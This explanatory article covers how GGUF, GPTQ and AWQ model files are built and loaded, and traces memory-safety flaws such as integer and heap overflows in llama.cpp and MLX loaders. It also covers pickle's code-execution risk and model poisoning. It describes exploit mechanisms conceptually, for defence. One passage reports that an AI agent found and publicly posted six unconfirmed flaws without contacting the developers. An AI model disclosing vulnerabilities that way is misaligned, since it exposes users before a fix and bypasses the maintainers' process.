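# Security risks of quantized LLM formats (GGUF, GPTQ, AWQ) and the native code that runs them

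## What are GGUF, GPTQ and AWQ, and what happens when such a model is loaded?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one small piece at a time. On disk it is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights, along with some settings and a vocabulary. Companies and hobbyists publish models for anyone to download, and people who run one on their own computer often use a compressed copy because the original does not fit in memory. People looking for a compressed copy are likely to see the names GGUF, GPTQ and AWQ. GGUF is a file format, while GPTQ and AWQ are compression methods, each named in the research paper that introduced it. People also use GPTQ and AWQ loosely to refer to the resulting files.

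GGUF, GPTQ and AWQ all involve quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. An inference engine is the program that loads the weights and generates text with them. llama.cpp is an open-source engine written in C and C++ that reads GGUF files and runs on anything from a laptop to a server. Ollama, written largely in Go, downloads models and runs them with code from the llama.cpp project. vLLM is commonly used for GPTQ and AWQ models and serves many users at once, usually on graphics processors (GPUs). Its Python front end calls compiled code.

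A model file from a stranger can put the computer that loads it at risk, even though the weights are data. The engine does arithmetic on numbers that the file's author chose, and much of the engine is written in languages that do not stop a wrong number from causing the program to read or write the wrong part of memory.

### Quantization, one block at a time

Published models commonly start out at 16 bits per weight. Mistral AI, for instance, usually releases its open models in BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format. Four bits can distinguish only sixteen values, which is far too few for a whole model, so quantizers cut the weights into small blocks and give each block its own scale. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, write the basic operation like this:

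Δ = max(|w|) / 2^(N−1)  and  Q(w) = Δ · Round(w / Δ)

Here w is the block, N is the number of bits, and Δ is the scale. With 4 bits, the divisor is 8. For example, a block of eight weights whose largest magnitude is 0.80 has a scale of 0.80 / 8 = 0.10.

| Weight | Divided by 0.10 | Rounded | Stored (plus 8) | Restored | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 9 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
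| −0.80 | −8.0 | −8 | 0 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 3.3 | 3 | 11 | 0.30 | −0.03 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 8 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| −0.47 | −4.7 | −5 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.03 |
| 0.61 | 6.1 | 6 | 14 | 0.60 | −0.01 |
| −0.02 | −0.2 | 0 | 8 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| 0.26 | 2.6 | 3 | 11 | 0.30 | +0.04 |

The file keeps the stored column and the one scale, and the original weights are gone for good. Adding 8 moves the integers into the range 0 to 15, which fits in half a byte. To get approximate weights back, the engine subtracts 8 and multiplies by the scale, a step called dequantization. No error here exceeds half the scale, 0.05. Small weights still suffer, since 0.04 and −0.02 have both become zero, and one unusually large weight coarsens the steps for everything else in its block. (If the largest weight had been +0.80, it would have rounded to +8, one more than a signed 4-bit number can hold. Implementations get round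 this by clipping it to 7 or by using a negative scale.)

GGUF's Q4_0 type does nearly this. According to *Module quant_std* on Docs.rs, each block stores 32 weights in 18 bytes, with 16 bytes for the 4-bit integers and 2 for the scale, which is 4.5 bits per weight.

A model with 7 billion weights takes 14 GB at 16 bits per weight. At exactly 4 bits it takes 3.5 GB, or about 3.9 GB with Q4_0's scales. The *GGUF quantization guide* gives the 16-bit size as about 13 GB, counting in multiples of 1,024 instead of 1,000. One file can mix several types, as Qwen's *llama.cpp* documentation explains, so the type names are only a rough guide to the average number of bits per weight. For example, the size table in Debian's *README.md* for llama.cpp lists IQ1_S at 2.0042 bits per weight for Llama 3.1 8B, with a file size of 1.87 GiB.

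### How GPTQ and AWQ pick their low-bit values

Rounding each weight to the nearest step ignores how the rounding affects the layer's output. A layer multiplies its weight matrix W by its inputs X, and the rest of the network receives only the product. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) therefore looks for quantized weights Ŵ that keep the squared error ‖WX − ŴX‖² small, using inputs from a small sample of data. It rounds the matrix one column at a time, measures the resulting error, and adjusts the remaining columns to offset it.

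For example, suppose two inputs are always equal, both weights are 0.34 and the scale is 0.10. Plain rounding gives 0.3 and 0.3, which sum to 0.6 instead of 0.68. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.3, adds the missing 0.04 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.38 to 0.4. The sum is now 0.7, so the output is more accurate, even though the second weight is further from its original value than it would be with plain rounding.

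In a real layer the right adjustment depends on how the inputs vary together, which the matrix H = 2XXᵀ captures. After rounding weight w_q, GPTQ shifts the remaining weights by

δ = −(w_q − quant(w_q)) / [H⁻¹]_qq · (H⁻¹)_:,q

The formula comes from an older method, Optimal Brain Quantization, which chose a separate best order for the weights in each row and was far too slow for large models. Frantar and colleagues found that the order makes little difference on large layers, so all rows can share one order and the inverse matrix needs updating only once per column instead of once per weight. They also process columns in batches of 128 and compute the inverse in a more stable way, because accumulated numerical errors could ruin some layers of large models. GPTQ, the resulting method, quantizes a model of 175 billion weights in about four GPU hours.

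AWQ builds on an experiment in which Lin and colleagues quantized OPT-6.7B, an older open model, to 3 bits but kept 1% of the weight channels at 16 bits. A channel here is the set of weights that multiply one input feature. Keeping the channels with the largest inputs at 16 bits reduced the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 23.54 to 11.39, compared with 10.86 for the unquantized model. Keeping the channels with the largest weights instead reduced it only to 22.37.

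Mixing 3-bit and 16-bit weights in one matrix is awkward for hardware, so AWQ instead protects the important channels by multiplying their weights by a factor s before rounding and dividing the matching inputs by s. Without rounding, this would leave the product unchanged. With s = 2, the weight 0.26 from the table becomes 0.52, which rounds to 0.5 and gives 0.25 when halved. The error is 0.01 instead of 0.04, and the block's scale stays the same because 0.80 is still its largest value. A very large s would push the scaled weights past that maximum and make the rounding steps coarser for the rest of the block. In the OPT-6.7B test, s = 2 was the best setting, with a perplexity of 11.92, and s = 4 was worse at 12.36. The full method sets s for each channel to its average input size raised to a power α. It tries values of α between 0 and 1 and keeps the one that changes the layer's output least.

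Lin and colleagues argue that GPTQ can overfit the sample data it uses to adjust the weights, and that AWQ is less prone to this because it takes only averages from the sample. Any such difference would affect the model's accuracy, but it hardly matters for the code that loads the model, because the engine receives arrays of packed integers and scales with both methods.

### What a GPTQ or AWQ checkpoint stores

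A checkpoint is the set of files that make up a saved model. For GPTQ and AWQ, these are usually safetensors files, which hold only arrays of numbers and a short header, along with a configuration file that gives the number of bits and the group size. A group, like the block above, is a run of weights that share one scale. danieldk.eu's *GPTQ Checkpoint Format* describes four arrays for every quantized layer. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, quantized to 4 bits in groups of 128, the arrays are as follows.

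| Array | What it holds | Shape | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| qweight | the low-bit weights, eight to a 32-bit integer | 512 × 4,096 | 8 MiB |
| scales | a 16-bit scale for each group and output | 32 × 4,096 | 256 KiB |
| qzeros | a zero point for each group and output, eight to an integer | 32 × 512 | 64 KiB |
| g_idx | the group number of each input | 4,096 | 16 KiB |

The same layer takes 32 MiB at 16 bits.

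The zero point is the stored integer that represents a weight of zero. In Q4_0 it is always 8. GPTQ can let it vary, which helps when most weights in a group are on one side of zero. For example, a group that runs from −0.2 to 1.3 fits into sixteen values spaced 0.1 apart, with a zero point of 2. To restore a weight for input i, the engine looks up the group number in g_idx[i], fetches that group's scale and zero point, subtracts the zero point from the stored integer and multiplies the result by the scale. The lookup is needed because GPTQ can optionally process the most influential columns first, and neighbouring inputs may then belong to different groups.

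The layout has a known bug. Many implementations subtract 1 from each zero point before packing it and add 1 after unpacking, and danieldk.eu shows that this turns a zero point of 0 into 1. Fixing this would break existing checkpoints, so a second version of the format appeared, and vLLM reads the version from the configuration and handles the zero points accordingly. The bug reduces accuracy and is not a security flaw, but it shows how much the meaning of these bytes depends on the program that reads them.

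An AWQ checkpoint has qweight, qzeros and scales but no g_idx. It packs eight neighbouring outputs into each integer in a non-standard order, whereas GPTQ packs eight inputs. The AWQ loader in vLLM normally rearranges the arrays into a GPTQ-like layout before passing them to a GPU kernel, a small program that runs on the graphics processor.

### Inside a GGUF file

GGUF stores everything in a single file. According to Debian's *gguf.md*, a packaged copy of the format's specification, the file begins with a 24-byte header containing the letters GGUF, a version number (currently 3), the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries. A tensor is an array of numbers with one or more dimensions, and each weight matrix is a tensor.

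The metadata come next, as a series of entries that each contain a key, a type code and a value. A string consists of a 64-bit length followed by the characters, with no end marker, and an array consists of an element type, a count and the elements. The entries carry what the engine needs to rebuild the network, such as the architecture name, number of layers, context length and whole vocabulary. The `tokenizer.chat_template` entry holds the chat template, a small text-formatting program that builds the exact prompt the model reads, and a hostile author can rewrite this template.

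A table with one row per tensor follows the metadata. Each row contains the tensor's name (at most 64 bytes), its number of dimensions (at most four), the length of each dimension, a type code (such as 2 for Q4_0), and the offset of its data from the start of the weight section. Zero bytes then pad the file to the next multiple of 32 bytes, unless the metadata sets a different alignment. The weights fill the rest of the file.

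The table does not give tensor sizes in bytes, so the loader has to calculate each one from the tensor's shape and type. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in Q4_0 has 16,777,216 weights, which are stored in 524,288 blocks and take up 9,437,184 bytes. Multiplying numbers taken directly from the file in this way causes much of the trouble with GGUF loaders.

A GGUF file contains no machine code, though people sometimes assume it does. Many older models came as pickle files, and pickle, Python's general way of saving objects, can run code on loading. In a GGUF file the architecture entry is just a word such as "llama", and the engine uses its own built-in implementation of that architecture. The specification in Debian has a heading for a computation graph, a list of operations that would let a file describe a new architecture, but it marks this as a future extension still under discussion. Even then,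 the engine would carry out the operations, and the list would contain no processor instructions. The chat template is the only part that runs in any sense, and it runs inside a template interpreter. A GGUF file can therefore take over a computer only through a mistake in the software that reads it.

### Native code and memory errors

Native code is code compiled for the processor, usually from C or C++, in which the programmer manages memory by hand. As it runs, the program requests a block of a certain size from a region called the heap, gets back an address, reads and writes from that address onwards, and eventually releases the block. Ordinary C does not check whether a write at position 500 falls inside a block of 400 bytes. Python and Go do check, as does Rust unless the programmer opts out. Such checks are most of what is meant by memory safety, the guarantee that a program touches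 only memory that belongs to the object it is using.

An integer overflow happens when an arithmetic result is too large for its storage and wraps around. One byte can hold 0 to 255, so 200 + 100 becomes 44. GGUF's counts and lengths are 64-bit numbers, which wrap only at about 18 quintillion. Legitimate models never come near that limit, but a malicious file can contain any 64-bit value in those fields.

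The wrapped number does damage when a program uses it to allocate 44 bytes and then copies in 300. This is a heap overflow, which means the program writes past the end of a block on the heap and overwrites adjacent memory. Often the program just crashes. Sometimes the overwritten memory holds an address that the program will later jump to, and an attacker may then be able to choose what runs next.

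An out-of-bounds read happens when a program reads memory outside the intended block, which can crash it or expose private data, such as another user's prompt. A use-after-free happens when a program uses a block of memory after releasing it, when the memory may already hold something else. An engine could do this if one thread unloads a model while another is still generating text with it.

One of these errors can lead to another. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes an integer overflow in llama.cpp's GGUF loader that could cause reads and writes outside a heap block.

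### From file to running model

llama.cpp's GGUF loader is a single C++ source file. Firefox's source tree includes an older copy, which Searchfox displays with the developers' comments, and a later copy on Hugging Face has more checks. Read side by side, the two copies give a good idea of which numbers in a GGUF file need watching.

The loader first checks the file's opening letters and version number against those it supports. It then reads the two counts and runs the metadata loop once per declared entry and the tensor loop once per declared tensor. Both copies reject negative counts and counts too large for the machine's address range. The older copy also uses the tensor count to allocate memory for the whole table up front. The later copy adds one row at a time, so if the count is inflated, the loader reaches the end of the file before using much memory.

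String lengths become allocation sizes. The older file reader reserves however many bytes the file declares and catches the error if memory runs out. The later one first rejects any string longer than 1 GiB or longer than what is left of the file. An array's count is both an allocation size and a loop limit, and the later copy caps it at about a billion elements and again compares it with the bytes remaining. (Both copies also reject arrays inside arrays, which the specification allows.)

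For each tensor, the loader multiplies the dimensions to get the number of weights. Before relying on the product, it checks for overflow in a standard way, by dividing the largest permitted value by one factor and comparing the result with the other. It then uses the tensor's shape and type to compute the distance in bytes between one row and the next. The engine uses that distance to calculate a memory address every time it fetches a row.

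The offsets are the most obvious way for a file to influence memory addresses. Both copies require each offset to equal the combined padded size of all the preceding tensors, so a file's author cannot point a tensor at an arbitrary location. The loader allocates one large block for the combined padded size of all the tensors plus a fixed overhead per tensor. The older copy checks for overflow when summing the tensor sizes, but not when multiplying the overhead by the number of tensors and adding the total. The later copy checks both calculations. The loader then reads all the weights into the block and sets each tensor's address to the start of the block plus the tensor's offset.

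An engine can also load only the table and leave the weights in the file. The operating system then maps the file into memory, so the program can read it like an ordinary block of memory. GGUF aligns its tensors partly to allow this. The engine still turns the offsets into addresses.

For a GPTQ model, Python code in vLLM reads the configuration and accepts bit widths of 2, 3, 4 or 8. The bit width and group size help set the shapes of the arrays that the code allocates, and it raises an error if the layer's input size is not a multiple of the group size. It fills the arrays from the checkpoint, then passes all four to compiled GPU code. The GPU code can use a group number from g_idx as an index into the scales array, so the number becomes part of a memory address. In the example layer, the groups run from 0 to 31, so a group number of 40 would point past the last row of scales unless an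 earlier step checked or replaced it. vLLM's usual path does replace g_idx, either with its sorting order or with an empty array.

Finally, the engine matches the stored tensors by name to the layers of its built-in architecture, sets up the vocabulary and reserves working memory for the conversation. The amount of memory grows with the context length, which may come from the file's metadata if the user has not set it. During generation, the weights normally stay in their low-bit form and the engine dequantizes them as it multiplies, so values from the file continue to determine memory addresses for as long as the model runs.

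## Why do these formats move attention from training to inference?

Most work on dangerous model files deals with pickle, because a pickle file can run code while it loads. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) briefly outlines a different concern for GGUF, GPTQ and AWQ. It argues that language models are now so large that users mostly run them instead of training them, and that the programs that run them depend on native code, so old memory-safety problems matter again. The paper proposes this as a topic for future research and does not test it. The argument applies fairly well to people who only run models, but less well to those who convert models for them, because converters still handle the older files.

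### What a training checkpoint has to restore

Someone who wants to continue training a model needs its weights, a working Python object with the right layers in the right order, and the training settings. For example, JSON files from XGBoost, a library for models built from decision trees, contain no executable code and are enough for making predictions, but they leave out some training settings. XGBoost's documentation recommends pickle for people who need those settings to resume training.

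Pickle can save almost any Python object because a pickle file is a short program. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how Python runs this program on a small virtual machine. Some instructions import a Python function by name, and others call that function with arguments taken from the file. Legitimate files need these instructions. For instance, an object that holds weights might be saved as the name of a function that reads the weights from disk, and Python rebuilds the object by calling that function.

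A pickle file can name a function for Python to call during loading, and ordinary pickle loading does not restrict which function. If the file names one that runs operating-system commands, those commands run with the user's permissions before the model generates any output. An attacker only has to get someone to load the file and does not need to exploit a bug.

### Files that hold only numbers

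Hugging Face, the company behind the largest site for sharing models, released safetensors in September 2022 to close this route. A safetensors file contains the length of its header, then a JSON header that lists the arrays and their types, then the numbers themselves. The loader has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so a file cannot trigger either. GGUF, released in August 2023, also relies on the engine to supply the model's code.

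A Python user who loads bare weights may still have to import the architecture code separately, and Digregorio and colleagues point out that code from an unverified source brings back the original danger.

Security was only part of the reason developers switched. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,032 model repositories that were older than safetensors and still active in 2024. In 95.7% of the 418 changes that added safetensors files, developers just accepted a conversion prepared by Hugging Face's automatic tool. Anyone can run the tool on any public repository, and the owner then receives a proposed change. Owners merged 13.9% of these proposals and left 83.5% open.

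In online discussions, some developers worried about pickle, while others complained that converted files crashed or gave worse results. When one person asked why anyone should use safetensors, a developer answered that much faster loading mattered more than the precaution. Hugging Face staff stressed security and merged 93% of their own proposals. The sample excludes repositories created after safetensors appeared, so it covers how old projects switched but not which formats new ones choose.

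### From permitted code to bugs in the reader

An attack through pickle uses a feature of the format, whereas an attack through safetensors or GGUF requires a bug in the program that reads the file, such as a missing length check, and a victim running a version with that bug. This is an improvement, and developers can fix a faulty length check without affecting legitimate files, while restricting pickle breaks some of them.

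The people exposed are also different. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face and found that the average downloaded model grew from 827 million weights in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025. Few people can train a model that size, but many can run a compressed copy. Among the most popular models, quantized ones rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. The median downloaded model was still small, at 406 million weights, so the change is concentrated among large models.

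llama.cpp did much to make this possible. Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, trace the project back to March 2023, when Georgi Gerganov wrote it to run Meta's LLaMA model on ordinary processors. Meta's own code assumed an expensive Nvidia graphics card. By March 2026 llama.cpp supported 17 kinds of hardware backend, each with its own device-specific code. Besides Ollama, the desktop program LM Studio relies on it, and Cyera's *Local AI Security Fragility*, a security vendor's account of its own research, adds internal company servers and offline phone apps to the list. Someone who loads a pickle file in Python is usually a programmer. Someone who opens a GGUF file in LM Studio may never have written a line of code, and a parser bug puts both at risk.

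### The people who convert the models

The file such a user opens often does not come from the company that trained the model. According to Longpre and colleagues, three groups that repackage models for particular programs (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for over 22% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Not all of those downloads were GGUF files. Comfy, for example, serves image-generation software.

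For GGUF, Liu and Tsai's *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. The 198 that contained usable files came from 61 publishers, and the paper describes the quantizer as usually a third party. Researchers also depend on third-party converters. *PRISM* (2026), which measures how quantized models drift from their originals, lists GGUF sources for seven models. Six of the files came from outside converters, and Qwen published the seventh itself.

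Some of these converters are individuals with a large following. The Hugging Face profile of one, bartowski, lists over 8,000 followers and a role as official model curator for LM Studio. It also shows two GGUF conversions of other people's models, published about an hour apart. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) quotes a user on the forum r/LocalLLaMA directing another to a converter who "takes quant requests".

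Users can do little to check the conversion. A signature from the model's maker covers the original weights, and a signature from the converter proves only who published the compressed file. Users could repeat the conversion and compare the results byte for byte, but Liu and Tsai found that none of the 198 repositories recorded enough information for that, mainly because GGUF has no field for the compiler and settings that built the quantizer. Liu and Tsai did reproduce seven of eight files exactly on an ordinary PC processor, using four repositories whose owner had disclosed most of the inputs. They had to supply the missing compiler setting and the list of which tensors received which type.

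### Pickle has not gone away

Pickle was still common well after safetensors and GGUF appeared. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues checked Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in 44.9% of them. About 21% had no other format. The 44.9% figure somewhat overstates the danger, because many of those repositories also have a safetensors copy, which a user may load instead. But of the repositories in the safetensors study that had accepted a conversion, 98.7% kept their old PyTorch files.

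PyTorch, the main library for training neural networks, now by default restricts pickle files to a short list of approved functions. This blocks the simple attack, but it also blocks some legitimate models. In a sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle, Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% contained a file the restricted loader would reject. Some libraries turn the restriction off in response. Nearly all the malicious models that researchers have found on Hugging Face use pickle, so the attackers who were detected had mostly not followed users to the newer formats.

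Quantizing a model also involves opening an untrusted file. The *PsyLite Technical Report* (2025), which describes a psychological-support chatbot, gives a typical procedure. The chatbot's developers started from a PyTorch `.bin` file, which normally contains pickle, and converted it to GGUF with either llama.cpp's script or a Hugging Face web service called gguf-my-repo. GPTQ and AWQ also require running the original model on sample text. People who download the finished file avoid pickle, but the person who converts the original may not, unless the conversion program uses a restricted loader or the original is already in safetensors.

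Casey and colleagues recount that in February 2024, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could hijack Hugging Face's safetensors conversion service. The service had to load pickle files to convert them, and it did so with PyTorch's ordinary loading function. It has proposed changes to more than 35,000 repositories, so compromising it is worth more to an attacker than compromising one user. The argument for shifting attention to inference tends to leave out this risk.

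Changing the file format also does not remove harmful behavior a model has learned. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks on the host computer from attacks on the model's predictions, such as poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data. An untampered conversion can turn a poisoned model into a well-formed GGUF file. Liu and Tsai note that repeating the conversion would not expose the poisoning, because a malicious model remains malicious when it is quantized correctly.

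### Six flaws in formats that were supposed to be data

The main part of the Politecnico study tests the idea that a file of data is safe to load because it is not code, a belief that also shapes how people think about GGUF. Digregorio and colleagues first reviewed the documentation of five machine-learning frameworks and five model-sharing sites. They then read the source code of two mechanisms that are presented as secure and still restore a whole model. These were the "safe mode" in Keras, a popular neural-network library, and Skops, a format for scikit-learn models. Both describe the model's structure in JSON.

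The team found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let an attacker run arbitrary code through a malicious file. The developers have fixed all six.

| Software | Missing check | Fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keras | The loader accepted Python functions from outside Keras as layers of the model | It imports only from a list of trusted modules |
| Keras | Keras's own internal functions stayed available, including one that turns safe mode off | It accepts only an approved class of Keras objects and blocks some internal functions |
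| Keras | The loader ignored the safe-mode setting for the older HDF5 format | The setting now covers HDF5 files |
| Skops | The loader did not check which attribute of an object a file specified | The user has to approve the attribute as well as the object's type |
| Skops | The loader checked a function's full name but used only part of it | The whole name must match the function that runs |
| Skops | A tool for writing model descriptions fell back on pickle-based loading without warning | The user has to allow pickle explicitly |

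When the researchers reported the HDF5 flaw, Google's security team declined to fix it and said it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary. The Keras developers then fixed the flaw. In an exchange about one of the Keras reports, Google's team wrote, "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code." Several weeks after the flaws became public, the researchers uploaded their test files to Hugging Face, with permission. The site labelled two of the three Skops attacks "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format.

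Labels like these influence people. The researchers surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, without telling them the survey was about security. When respondents saw Keras code with safe mode off, 44 worried that the model might run arbitrary code. With safe mode on, only 8 did, and the average comfort rating rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10. PyTorch's restricted loader had a smaller effect, raising comfort from 5.9 to 7.0. Of the 53 respondents, 39 felt more comfortable loading models from a site that scans its files. The sample is small and was recruited through social media and personal contacts, so the figures are only indicative. The difference between the two Keras examples is still hard to dismiss, because the same people rated both and only the safe mode setting changed.

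Digregorio and colleagues conclude that a file format cannot guarantee safe loading, because safety depends on what the file contains and how the loader processes it. They tested neither safetensors nor GGUF, and the six flaws they found do not directly apply to either format. Keras and Skops files contain the names of Python functions and objects for the loader to look up, which recreates pickle's problem. Safetensors headers and GGUF metadata contain nothing similar, except for GGUF's chat template, which runs in its own interpreter. The need to examine the loader before trusting the format still applies. For GGUF, that mostly means examining how C and C++ code handles the lengths, counts and dimensions in an untrusted file.

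## How can a malformed GGUF file corrupt memory?

Most known memory flaws in GGUF loaders begin with an integer overflow when the loader calculates a size. Loaders use 64-bit numbers, but the overflow is easier to follow with 16-bit numbers, where the largest value is 65,535.

Suppose a file declares a table of 8,193 entries of 8 bytes each. The table needs 8,193 × 8 = 65,544 bytes, which does not fit in 16 bits, so the size wraps around to 65,544 − 65,536 = 8. The program then allocates 8 bytes, enough for one entry. The loop that fills the table still uses the original count, because 8,193 does fit in 16 bits. It writes one entry inside the block and the other 8,192 past the end, overwriting whatever the program keeps there.

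The program has to check the count before it multiplies, because an overflowed result such as 8 looks like a reasonable size. In 16 bits, the largest safe count of 8-byte entries is 8,191, which is 65,535 divided by 8 and rounded down. In 64 bits, the limit is about 2.3 quintillion, so ordinary testing with real models does not expose a missing check.

### The flaws of early 2024

In January 2024, llama.cpp's GGUF loader had almost no checks of this kind. *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*, Archibald's post for the software company Databricks, describes six flaws that arose because the loader used numbers from the file without checking them. Archibald reported the flaws on 23 January, and the developers merged patches on 29 January. That day, Francesco Benvenuto of Talos, Cisco's security research group, contacted the project about largely the same flaws, which he had found independently.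 Talos published its reports, including *CVE-2024-21825*, on 26 February.

| Number from the file | What the loader did with it | Missing check | Check in later versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metadata entry count | Multiplied it by 48 bytes to size a table | Does the product fit in 64 bits? | Rejects counts above the largest size divided by the entry size |
| Tensor count | Multiplied it by 88 bytes to size a table | Does the product fit? | Rejects counts above the same kind of limit |
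| String length | Added 1 and allocated that many bytes | Does the sum fit? | Rejects strings over 1 GiB or longer than the rest of the file |
| Array length | Multiplied it by the element size (16 bytes for strings) | Does the product fit? | Caps the count and compares it with the rest of the file |
| Array element type | Used it as a position in a table of sizes | Does the type exist? | Rejects unknown types |
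| Number of dimensions | Read that many lengths into space for four | Is it four or fewer? | Rejects anything above four |

The string flaw comes from an addition. C code usually expects an end marker after a string, so the loader added one byte to the declared length when it allocated memory. If the declared length was the largest 64-bit number, adding 1 gave 0. The loader then got a tiny block and, as Talos showed, copied the text into it using the original length.

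The loader never checked the number of dimensions against the format's limit of four. Talos reported this flaw, which does not involve integer wrapping, but Archibald's post does not list it.

Archibald considered the overflows "fairly easy to exploit" because they overwrite neighbouring memory with values from the file or pointers to them. Talos gave its findings a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. The patches covered all of them. In his link blog *26th March 2024*, Willison (2024) told readers to upgrade any llama.cpp installation more than a month old.

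The two teams obtained separate CVE numbers, the public identifiers for software flaws. The unchecked metadata count is CVE-2024-25664 in Archibald's post and CVE-2024-23605 in the Talos report, so a tally of the loader's CVEs includes that flaw twice.

### Why checking each field is not enough

Later versions of the loader check the counts as they read them. Researchers have since found flaws in the steps that follow, where software converts or combines numbers that each look acceptable on their own.

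| Flaw | Published | Step without an adequate check | Fixed in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2025-49847, llama.cpp | 14 June 2025 | Converting a vocabulary entry's length to a smaller type | Build b5662 |
| CVE-2025-53630, llama.cpp | 10 July 2025 | Adding up the tensor sizes | Commit 26a48ad |
| CVE-2025-62609, MLX | 21 November 2025 | Using an address and sizes from another library | Version 0.29.4 |
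| CVE-2026-27940, llama.cpp | 12 March 2026 | Adding overhead to the total tensor size | Build b8146 |
| CVE-2026-33298, llama.cpp | 18 March 2026 | Turning a tensor's shape into bytes | Build b7824 |

The vocabulary flaw, which llama.cpp (2025) disclosed in June, occurred despite an existing size check. Before copying a vocabulary entry, the code compared the entry's length with the size of the destination, but it first converted the length to a signed 32-bit number, which can be negative. The same kind of conversion in 16 bits would turn a length of 40,000 into −25,536. A negative length is smaller than any destination size, so the check passed even when the entry was too long. The code then copied the entry using its original length.

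CVE-2025-53630 is an integer overflow in the sum of the tensor sizes. Suppose a 16-bit loader reads a file with two tensors, A of 40,000 bytes and B of 25,600. Both sizes are valid, but their sum, 65,600, wraps to 64. B passes the loader's offset check because its offset, 40,000, equals the size of A. The loader then allocates 64 bytes and sets B's address 40,000 bytes after the start of that block.

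The bad read or write happens later, when the program first uses tensor B. The public test for the flaw used a small llama.cpp tool that prints the first few values of each tensor, and the tool crashed when it reached the second tensor. The faulty allocation happens only if a program asks the loader to read the weights along with the table. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists the flaw as fixed, and Debian's security tracker shows fixed versions of both packages that contain the code.

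The 2025 fix for CVE-2025-53630 "overlooked some areas" of the same function (GCVE, 2026), including the next calculation, which adds the fixed overhead for each tensor. The resulting vulnerability, CVE-2026-27940, is arguably worse because the loader itself writes at least 528 bytes from the file past the end of the block, whereas the damage from CVE-2025-53630 depends on what the program later does with a bad address.

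A single tensor can trigger CVE-2026-33298. According to llama.cpp's *Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow in GGUF Tensor Parsing* (2026), the loader checked that the number of weights fit in 64 bits, but not that the number of bytes did. If the limit were 16 bits, a tensor with 16,385 weights would pass this check, but at 4 bytes per weight it would need 65,540 bytes, which wraps around to 4.

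For ordinary unquantized types, the function behind this flaw calculates the size of a tensor as

size = s + (n₁ − 1)·b₁ + (n₂ − 1)·b₂ + (n₃ − 1)·b₃ + (n₄ − 1)·b₄

where s is the number of bytes per weight, each n is the length of a dimension, and each b is the distance in bytes between neighbours along that dimension. A 3 × 2 matrix of 4-byte weights has distances of 4 and 12 bytes, so its size is 4 + 2·4 + 1·12 = 24 bytes, as it should be. (The unused dimensions have length 1 and add nothing.) Any of the products can wrap if a dimension is large enough. In the advisory's example, the function returned about 4 MB for a tensor that would really take up exabytes. The rule about offsets cannot catch this, because the loader works out the expected offsets from the same wrong sizes.

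The advisory lists builds before b7437 as affected but b7824 as patched, so it is unclear whether the builds in between are vulnerable. The official record at GCVE (2026) also points to b7824. Because b8146 came later, it and all newer builds include the fixes for all four llama.cpp flaws in the table.

These fixes don't protect programs that have their own GGUF code. For example, Ollama's loader and MLX, a library for machine learning on Apple's chips, have each had a memory flaw. MLX uses a separate library, gguflib, to read the file. MLX's *Wild Pointer Dereference in load_gguf()* (2025) shows that MLX copied each tensor from an address supplied by gguflib without checking the address. MLX also allocated memory based on one field but calculated how much to copy by multiplying the number of weights by the bytes per weight, without checking that the two sizes matched.

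Three researchers at ARIMLABS found the MLX flaw by fuzzing, or automatically testing a program with many altered inputs. They suggested a fix that rejects an address of zero, but the address in their crash log was not zero, so the fix would not have prevented that crash. MLX's developers list version 0.29.4 as patched.

A loader therefore has to check the numbers it calculates as well as the ones it reads. The llama.cpp advisory recommends checked arithmetic, meaning functions that multiply two numbers and report an error if the result does not fit. Comparing sizes with the length of the file also helps, and *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) traces both wrapped sizes and out-of-bounds access to loaders that skip this comparison. The overflow check has to come first, because a tensor size of exabytes that has already wrapped to 4 MB will appear to fit in a 5 GB file.

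### Six more claims in May 2026

On 15 May 2026, a user identified only by the number 135266653 reported six more flaws in llama.cpp's GGUF code to oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software (135266653, *Security Advisory*, 2026). The full version (Openwall, *Security Advisory*, 2026) credits the discovery to Hermes Agent, an AI agent from Nous Research, and gives the same date for discovery and publication. Its timeline includes no contact with the developers.

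The llama.cpp project instead asks researchers, in its *Security Policy*, to report flaws privately, include a working demonstration and allow at least 90 days for a fix. It also rules out reports written entirely by AI. That January, the developer ngxson (2026, *security*) narrowed the policy's definition of a vulnerability, but the policy still covers the C++ loader and the Python reader criticised in the post.

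There is no public sign that the maintainers accepted any of the six claims. The archived post has no reply from them, and Techtimes' *llama.cpp GGUF Parser Flaws* reported that none of the claims had a CVE number. This does not prove the claims wrong, since Tokarev and Itach say the project closed several reports of their own without fixing the flaws.

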